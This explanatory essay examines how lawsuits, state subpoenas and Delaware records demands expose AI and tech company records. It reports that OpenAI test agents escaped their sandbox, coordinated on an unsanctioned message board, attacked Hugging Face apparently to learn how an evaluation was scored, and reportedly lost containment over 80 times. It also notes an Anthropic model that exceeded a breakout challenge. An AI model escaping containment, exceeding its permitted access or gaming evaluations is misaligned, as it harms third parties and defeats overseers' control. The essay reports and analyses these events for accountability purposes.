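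Doe's lawyers claim that OpenAI has never publicly disclosed a "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier, software that automatically flags content about such weapons. They did not learn of it through discovery. Doe has no direct access to the man's conversations, but she knows about the flag because he habitually blind-copied her on his emails, including his correspondence with OpenAI.

If the complaint reproduces the emails accurately, they are good evidence that OpenAI uses this category and reversed its decision within a day. They don't mention an automated classifier or who reopened the account, although the lawyers allege that a human reviewer did. Edelson PC also infers that content about such weapons must be a widespread problem on ChatGPT because OpenAI has a special flag for it. That doesn't follow, since a company might sensibly create a flag for something very rare. It might also have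 a good reason not to disclose how the flag works.

The reason for the reversal matters more than the name of the flag. The man was sending ChatGPT enormous amounts of strange material about breathing and suffocation, and the software may have wrongly flagged some of it as weapons research. In that case, OpenAI could have been right that he wasn't researching weapons and still have missed that he was dangerous. The reviewer's notes, if there are any, would show which messages triggered the flag and whether anyone read the rest.

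On 13 April 2026, days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). An emergency order like this protects someone who may be in danger and decides nothing about the classifier. OpenAI will likely defend itself as it has in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported. The first argument would be harder to make against Doe, because she wrote to OpenAI about her stalker in November 2025 and its support desk called her report "extremely serious and troubling."

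### The Character.AI settlement

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to one of the characters. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward and was willing, at that stage, to treat the app as a product. OpenAI is now contesting the same point in San Francisco.

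Garcia's case was set for trial in November 2026, but court filings in January 2026 showed that the companies had agreed to settle with her and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms were not disclosed. No court had decided whether Character.AI was liable, and a settlement is not an admission of liability.

The public had seen far more evidence from the children's side than from the company's, because parents can find conversations on a phone. At a trial, lawyers would probably have cross-examined executives about why they let children use the app, what their staff had warned them about, and what Google knew when it made its deal. Whatever Character.AI had already handed over in discovery will probably stay private.

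The families may have had good reasons to settle, including not wanting strangers to examine a dead child's conversations in court. The lawsuits may also have made the app safer. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, before the settlement. But parents choosing among other companion apps learned little about how such a company weighs the risks.

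### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta went to trial and also revealed internal messages about chatbots, but the jury did not punish Meta for its chatbots.

The state sued in December 2023 over Facebook and Instagram. Investigators had created a profile of a 13-year-old girl, and adults soon sent it sexual messages. Chatbots came into the case two years later. In October 2025 Meta argued that chatbot records were irrelevant and that producing them so close to trial was "entirely infeasible," but the state won the argument on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Internal documents about chatbots became public on 26 January 2026, less than twelve weeks later.

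Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reported that, according to those documents, Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. In one exchange, quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision." The documents also indicate that Zuckerberg did not want the chatbots to have "explicit" conversations with minors.

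Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." The state did choose the quotations, and in the exchange about parental controls, one employee was telling another what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. The exchange is good evidence that staff asked for the controls and did not get them, but weaker evidence that Zuckerberg personally refused, because managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. Meta could clarify his role by releasing the rest of the exchange or a record of the decision.

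Meta's later actions suggest that the staff had a point. It announced parental tools for its AI characters in October 2025, and the week before the messages were released, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until the tools were ready. When the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that the chatbots could have sexual conversations with minors, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for young people. The messages cast doubt on that denial, but it was too vague for any document to disprove.

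A jury heard the first part of the case between 2 February and 24 March 2026. The evidence was about the risks on Meta's platforms and whether the company had misrepresented them, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The judge's description of the jurors' task does not mention chatbots. The jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used one if it had. They decided on 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

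*Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) describes trial documents that are also about social media. In one set, employees calculated that Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to encrypt Messenger by default would affect Meta's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material.

Chatbots did come up in the second part, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury in May. He found that harm on Meta's platforms "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way," citing testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the January messages or establish who rejected the parental controls.

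In August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and make changes, including restrictions on its chatbots. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta has said it will appeal. The state had also asked for a monitor who could examine Meta's internal systems, take confidential reports from employees and publish the results. Huamani and Schuettler report that the court will supervise the changes. Any public reports from that supervision could reveal more about Meta's present conduct than the trial did, since most of the trial evidence was several years old.

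### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee had dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car went through a T-intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

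Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot," a file with what its cameras had detected, and Tesla's servers confirmed they had received it. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. When the victims' lawyers asked for the file, Tesla said it did not have the data. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how the lawyers got it anyway.

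The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's Autopilot computer, and the lawyers retrieved it in 2024. Tesla suggested switching it on to see what was there. The lawyers' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because starting the computer could have overwritten the evidence. After long negotiations, he worked from a copy of its contents. That October, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it in 2019.

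Tesla then acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury. He said Tesla had been "clumsy" and had no reason to hide data that helped its defense. The victims' lawyers thought too much had gone wrong for it to be an accident. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's database, which is hard to reconcile with the file having been on its servers all along.

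Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, which leaves open whether the company was dishonest or disorganized. She still ordered it to pay what the victims had spent recovering the data. The jury saw the file only because it could be recovered from a computer in a police storeroom.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, but most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out.

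Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister were also unusual plaintiffs because, by their account, they turned down a confidential settlement offer from Tesla. They said they gave up "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Tesla declined to comment. If they had accepted the offer, the crash data might be as private today as Character.AI's internal messages.

Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, calling the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue," and the case is now before a federal appeals court. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July 2026 to cancel the award or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to a little under $130 million. The attorneys general argue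 that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. Tesla may end up paying much less, or nothing, but the data will remain public.

### What logs can settle

A minor episode in the Tesla case shows why logs are good evidence. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla's records showed that the computer had transmitted data during the inspection, and the company withdrew his testimony. He may well have honestly forgotten.

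Machines log events automatically as they happen, usually before anyone expects a lawsuit. An email contains only what its writer noticed and chose to mention, and a witness may testify years later. Logs are also easier to check against each other. For example, Tesla could no longer say it lacked the snapshot once the car's files included Tesla's confirmation of receipt.

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and was planning a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. The snapshot did not settle who was to blame. Smith argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and the victims' lawyers replied that the car never warned him the road was ending. Both arguments can be true, and the jury split the blame. Logs can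 also help the company. In a fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Chatbot developers can keep similar logs of the conversation, the exact model version, any safety flag and any action a reviewer took on it. In Doe's case, such a log could show who reopened the account, when, and which messages they had looked at before doing so.

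Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have no crashed car from which to recover missing data. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving cars, explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla sends crash data to the company but also keeps a fuller set on a memory card behind the dashboard. A chatbot's user may have the conversation. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" had come up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. But the flags, reviews and test results are on OpenAI's servers, and if OpenAI said it could not find them, the families would have nowhere else to look. Recovering data independently is getting harder with cars too. Greentheonly said that Tesla has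 restricted access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Which dangers produce a plaintiff

Private suits like these need an injured plaintiff, and several of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most do not produce one.

Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer releases it anyway. Until someone tries to make the weapon, nobody has an injury to sue over, and the test results can stay private. If a model used only inside the company sabotages research or gets around monitoring, the main victim is the developer, so a lawsuit is unlikely to expose what happened. Lawsuits are just as unlikely to expose near misses. When OpenAI's model made up earnings figures, the public found out because OpenAI disclosed it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are skeptical that anyone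 could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have reason to bring up catastrophic risks because doing so makes a company look reckless. This is presumably why the rushed tests of GPT-4o and the "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag appear in suits about suicide and stalking. But these courts can decide who was responsible for the injuries without deciding whether OpenAI tested properly for those risks.

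State governments can bring broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, accusing the company of making unfounded safety claims and releasing models without enough testing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, and that Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. These are still allegations, and the states base the ones about agents on what OpenAI itself has admitted.

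The New Mexico jury estimated how many young people Meta had misled about the risks, and did not need to identify 75,000 injured children by name. A state could try the same approach with users who relied on a false system card, which would make the developer's test results central to the case. California has gone further and sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which was a security incident rather than an injury to a consumer.

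## State investigations of OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

A state attorney general can demand a company's records before anyone has filed a lawsuit, even without an injured customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. At least two states then sent OpenAI subpoenas. One of them, California, sued in November and alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

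### How a state can demand records before it sues

An investigative subpoena can order a company to hand over documents or send someone to testify. California's Government Code gives the attorney general this power over matters his office may investigate, and many states' consumer-protection laws grant a similar power. The state needs very little evidence to begin. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated," or just to confirm that nobody is breaking it. However, the subject must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the records must be reasonably relevant.

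An attorney general can ask for the test log before deciding whether to sue, whereas Corvane's customer had to write a plausible complaint without having seen it.

A company can still withhold privileged material, as in a lawsuit, and object that a request is too vague or too burdensome. It can't invoke the right against self-incrimination, which corporations don't have. Trade secrets are hard to withhold altogether, so companies usually ask for confidential treatment. Lawyers negotiate most of this, and a large company may deliver its documents in batches over several months.

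If the company won't comply, the attorney general has to ask a judge for an order, because he cannot punish the company himself. A company that disobeys the order risks being held in contempt of court. The attorney general can also sue over the underlying conduct and get the records through discovery.

The public usually doesn't see the information gathered in these investigations. California law generally forbids officials from revealing what they learn from subpoenaed private records, though there are exceptions, including presenting it in court. If California had not sued, what OpenAI told the state could have stayed private indefinitely.

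### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack. To measure this accurately, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, as KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

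Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but anyone who read only OpenAI's account could easily have concluded that the agents had not accessed anyone's data.

### Who disclosed what

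| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Who released it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Later in July | The attacker was OpenAI's own models | OpenAI |
| 3 August | Which records fifteen states wanted OpenAI to keep | The states |
| 24 August | Alabama had issued a subpoena | Alabama |
| 26 August | OpenAI's fuller account of the intrusion, with its planned fixes | OpenAI |
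| August | How many agents took part, and their apparent motive | METR |
| 16 September | Six other incidents of models misbehaving | OpenAI |
| 1 October | California had issued a subpoena | California |
| 16 November | OpenAI had reportedly admitted more than 80 losses of control | California |

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role in the intrusion in July. According to KQED, California's AI safety law did not require it to report the intrusion. But Hugging Face had already published its own account and contacted the FBI, so OpenAI could not count on its role staying secret.

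On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, asking OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could run one safely and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), relies entirely on public sources, including press reports. In some of these reports, anonymous people described earlier warning signs, such as disconnected monitoring systems and notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's controls. The letter therefore adds no independent evidence of these warning signs.

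The most useful part of the letter lists eleven kinds of material for OpenAI to preserve. They include records of how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, its internal reviews, any similar incidents, and staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing. The states could not punish OpenAI just for ignoring the letter, but after 3 August the company could hardly claim it had no reason to expect a lawsuit.

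The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released an experimental artificial intelligence model." This is misleading because the model escaped from a test and OpenAI had not offered it to anyone. The difference matters legally because many of OpenAI's published promises concern what it does before a release.

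Alabama, one of the fifteen, went further on 24 August. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, announced a subpoena for "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information" to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The announcement revealed nothing about OpenAI's records.

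Two days later, OpenAI published its technical report. In it, the company acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

METR's investigation, also published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The fifteen states, by contrast, had written that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, and Hugging Face also thought they were after the test's answers. A lawyer working from emails could not easily establish the motive, because doing so requires studying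 the agents' reasoning.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his investigation of OpenAI around the beginning of September. His office served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued less than seven weeks later.

### What California's complaint rests on

The 31-page *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office makes all of its factual allegations on "information and belief." Formally, that makes them the weakest kind of evidence, but some of them are much better supported than others.

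| What California alleges | What supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it was testing | OpenAI's public account |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | A statement by OpenAI to the state, which the public has not seen |
| OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public or redacted material | The state's knowledge of what it received |
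| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | OpenAI's published statements, plus an inference from the attack |
| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape | Unclear, although press reports quoting anonymous sources describe similar signs |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" and due to a culture of putting growth first | Argument |

The first two allegations are nearly undisputed, since a company has little reason to invent an account in which its own agents attacked someone for days without it noticing.

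The figure of 80 incidents is the most important new fact because, if the state has reported it correctly, OpenAI itself admitted to it, and only OpenAI was in a position to count. The wording is "over 80 times" in the complaint and "at least 80" in Bonta's press release, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Reports also differ on how many incidents OpenAI had made public. Xinhua gives 27, and Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28. By either count, the public had not heard about roughly two thirds of the incidents.

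The complaint doesn't establish that there were fifty more attacks like the one on Hugging Face. "Lost control" may be the state's phrase rather than OpenAI's, and it could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a break-in. OpenAI may also have counted incidents differently for the two audiences, or still been investigating some of them. The company's answer to the subpoena, with a dated list of incidents, would resolve most of these uncertainties.

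If the state is right, some of the incidents were serious. Focal News reports that the unnamed victims include a federal agency, a law enforcement agency, educational institutions and small businesses. California also alleges that agents attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organizations. The complaint doesn't name them, so a school district could not tell from reading the complaint whether it was one of them.

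The allegation that OpenAI misled the public is the closest to the safety claims discussed above. According to California, OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Headwaters Wire, in an AI-assisted summary of the filing, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of not implementing the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. Anyone can check what OpenAI published, and the intrusion is strong evidence that the monitoring failed in July. But the monitoring could have been in place and still missed the attack, so to prove the allegation fully, California would need records of which test runs OpenAI was monitoring, and when.

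California may not need to prove what executives knew, because its Unfair Competition Law can apply to a statement that is likely to deceive the public even if nobody intended to deceive. This makes the case easier to win, but the state could win without anyone finding out whether OpenAI's leaders knew their assurances were wrong.

The state is less certain about the earlier warnings than its publicity suggests. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, while Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags," as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Reading an alert and carrying on is worse than missing it because nobody was looking, though both are serious failures. Dated alerts and any staff replies would show which happened.

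California knows firsthand how OpenAI responded to its subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. "Smattering" is a lawyer's characterization, and a large company could reasonably need more than seven weeks to search its files. The redactions are harder to explain. Privilege doesn't usually cover messages a company has already sent to outsiders, so OpenAI would need another reason, such as protecting victims' identities or security details. California could test that reason by asking a judge to enforce the subpoena. The remedies Xinhua lists don't include such an order, but discovery in the lawsuit could produce the same records.

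Headwaters Wire also reports that, according to the state, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, and the pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI has separately claimed that it paused one kind of training for two weeks. If these were the same pause, either it began before the announcement or one of the accounts is wrong.

The fines may not matter much, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted the people misled, as the jury did in New Mexico v. Meta, the total could be far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to accept court orders on its practices. Focal News reports that the orders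 would include stronger oversight of agent testing and fuller disclosure of incidents.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement to CNBC in which a spokesperson pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report it commissioned (presumably METR's), its notices to affected organizations, and a new framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models. The company also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

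Much of this is true, and OpenAI has published more about its failures than most of its competitors. But the published reports cover only some of the incidents. The statement Smalley quotes doesn't dispute the figure of 80 or explain why so many of the incidents were not public.

OpenAI's other defense was that the state seems to have singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found, as its spokesman Drew Pusateri argued in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is hard to check how common the problem is because, as KQED reported in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. In Anthropic's case, a researcher had challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out and send a message, and the model went further than he had asked. Other developers might have had no escapes, or might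 not have disclosed them.

If the developer that discloses the most also gets sued first, its competitors may decide to disclose less. But California is suing largely over what OpenAI allegedly did not disclose, and over a break-in at another company. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe into other developers as well as OpenAI. Even if every laboratory has the same problem, OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards may still be inaccurate.

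### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California's attorney general, Bonta, already had a role in overseeing OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit and he supervises charitable assets in the state. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation cites court decisions that authorize and require him to make sure such assets serve their charitable purpose. OpenAI therefore wanted his agreement before it restructured its for-profit business in October 2025.

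The resulting memorandum of understanding is binding and includes security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. It requires a safety and security committee that reviews each of OpenAI's models. The committee is part of the nonprofit and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board. He is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

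The intrusion exposed two weaknesses in these terms. The power to halt a release does little to contain a model that escapes during testing, months before anyone might propose releasing it. The committee also depends on information from OpenAI, which by its own account did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. The committee's minutes would show whether it had reviewed the plan to test these models without their usual filters, and what it did when it heard about the intrusion.

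The chair's right to information does not itself give the state access. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," so he may have learned something informally, but his office still had to subpoena OpenAI's records and considered the answer inadequate. The agreement evidently did not give California enough access to get a full list of incidents. The suit relies on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, and Xinhua's list of the claims does not include breach of the agreement.

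### Florida's earlier suit

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, six weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The suit is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. PPC Land (2026) describes a complaint of more than 80 pages and ten counts against five OpenAI companies and Altman personally, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported OpenAI's response that it keeps training ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real help.

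Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fortune (2026). In its complaint, however, his office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else on information and belief, so the complaint does not show that Florida had obtained the warnings. State prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation, after they read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting. Investigators can obtain more evidence in a criminal case, but much of it stays secret unless they bring charges.

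### What compulsion has added so far

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face intrusion came from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face revealed the attack, OpenAI identified its models and explained how they got out, and METR studied what the agents were trying to do. California's complaint uses the same figures as METR: 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. All of this was public within about six weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, much faster than in any of the tobacco, PFOA or opioid cases.

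Compelled disclosure has so far produced only a total number of incidents and a rough description of the victims. The total is still useful because OpenAI had chosen which incidents to describe, and outsiders could not tell what share it had published. METR's investigation covered a single episode, so it could not show that share either. A state can ask for every incident, including those over which no victim would ever sue.

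California has not yet published OpenAI's answer to the subpoena, so people have to rely on the attorney general's description of it. Defendants in California courts normally have thirty days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's deadline could not fall before the middle of December, though it was free to respond sooner. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the state can demand the full list in discovery, but a protective order would probably keep it from the public at least until someone filed it in court.

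## Shareholder demands and securities suits

California could demand OpenAI's records because its attorney general has subpoena power. Shareholders don't have that power, but even if no customer was injured, they can inspect some of a company's records under Delaware law or sue for securities fraud, claiming that false statements misled people who traded the stock.

### The right to inspect

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are both Delaware corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder inspect certain books and records for a purpose related to owning the stock. The stockholder must send the company a written demand, under oath, that describes what she wants and why. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, to order the inspection.

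Stockholders who want to investigate possible wrongdoing by directors need a "credible basis" to suspect it, which is a low bar. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court accepted lawsuits and investigations against Amazon as a basis because they had advanced beyond untested allegations. In another case, a Chancery judge accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources. According to *Hindsight Is 20/20* (Rosenello and Brown, 2026), a divided Delaware Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that judges may also consider evidence that emerged after the demand, but only in exceptional circumstances.

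### The directors' duty to oversee

Stockholders often use these records to prepare a suit claiming that directors failed to oversee a serious risk. They bring the suit on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company.

The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a health-care company that had pleaded guilty over payments to doctors. Directors can be liable if they never tried to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The stockholder must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were careless. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

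*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee safety. Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, no board committee handled food safety, managers did not have to brief the board on it regularly, and they passed on favorable reports but withheld unfavorable ones. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It held that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk this central to the business, and that a company's compliance with food regulations does not prove its board made that effort.

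### Boeing's minutes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Pension funds that owned Boeing stock used section 220 to find out what the directors had done about safety, and received more than 44,100 documents totaling over 630,000 pages.

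The gaps in these records were as useful as their contents. The board's committee charters did not mention airplane safety, and the audit committee never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX while Boeing was developing it. Employees' safety complaints went to an internal review group that had no link to the board. The directors first held a call about the October crash 25 days after it happened. The call was optional, and nobody took minutes. At their December meeting they allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. On 25 February 2019, 13 days before the second crash, they decided to delay any investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

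David Calhoun, then the lead director, later told newspapers that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. The minutes and agendas from November 2018 to March 2019 contain no discussion of grounding.

The directors moved to dismiss the suit. They pointed to presentations that called safety an "enduring value" and argued that they had monitored safety by following the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the plane. In September 2021, Chancery judge Zurn rejected their argument and let the oversight claim proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). She found that the board had followed certification mainly for its effect on production schedules and revenue. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a claim over the former chief executive's retirement package.

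Zurn ruled only that the suit could proceed, not that the directors had breached their duty. But she had read the documents both sides submitted, and she inferred that Boeing would have produced any records favorable to the directors if it had them. This makes her account considerably better evidence than an ordinary ruling on a motion to dismiss.

The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The settlement recovered roughly 1% of what the crashes had cost the company, which *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) put at about $22.5 billion. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with safety experience and create an ombudsperson role to hear employees' safety concerns, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing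 Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. The company said it had already taken "significant actions" to strengthen safety.

Reporters and investigators exposed most of the plane's technical faults, and the inspection revealed the board's role. By September 2021 at the latest, the public could read about the directors' decision to delay the investigation, about two and a half years after they made it.

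### What Delaware changed in 2025

A stockholder who made the same demand today would probably receive much less. Amendments to Delaware law now define "books and records" as a fixed list of formal documents. The amendments cover demands made after 17 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). The list includes minutes of the board and its committees, and materials they received in connection with actions they took. It does not include emails, messages between managers or test results.

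A court can order more records in two situations. If the company has no minutes, for example, the stockholder may get their "functional equivalent." Otherwise she must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are "necessary and essential." According to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026), a Chancery magistrate ordered some additional documents under the second exception in December 2025, but the stockholder wanted to value her shares, not investigate wrongdoing.

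Emails were already the exception before the amendments, as Morris James (2026) notes, but they mattered a great deal in the Boeing case. The minutes supported the claim that the board had no system for monitoring safety, but the clearest sign Zurn found that directors knew this was wrong was an email from one of them, Arthur Collins. Five days after the second crash, he proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality and recalled that at another company where he and Calhoun had been directors, every board meeting began with product safety. Without that email the case would have been weaker, though it might still have survived, since the *Marchand* court had inferred such knowledge from gaps in the record.

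The company can also insist on confidentiality, redact anything unrelated to the stockholder's purpose, and require that a judge may consider the full records if she sues. The last rule seems fair, because if a Corvane stockholder quoted the engineer's "We're shipping Tern without the bio results," the judge could also read that the old version had passed.

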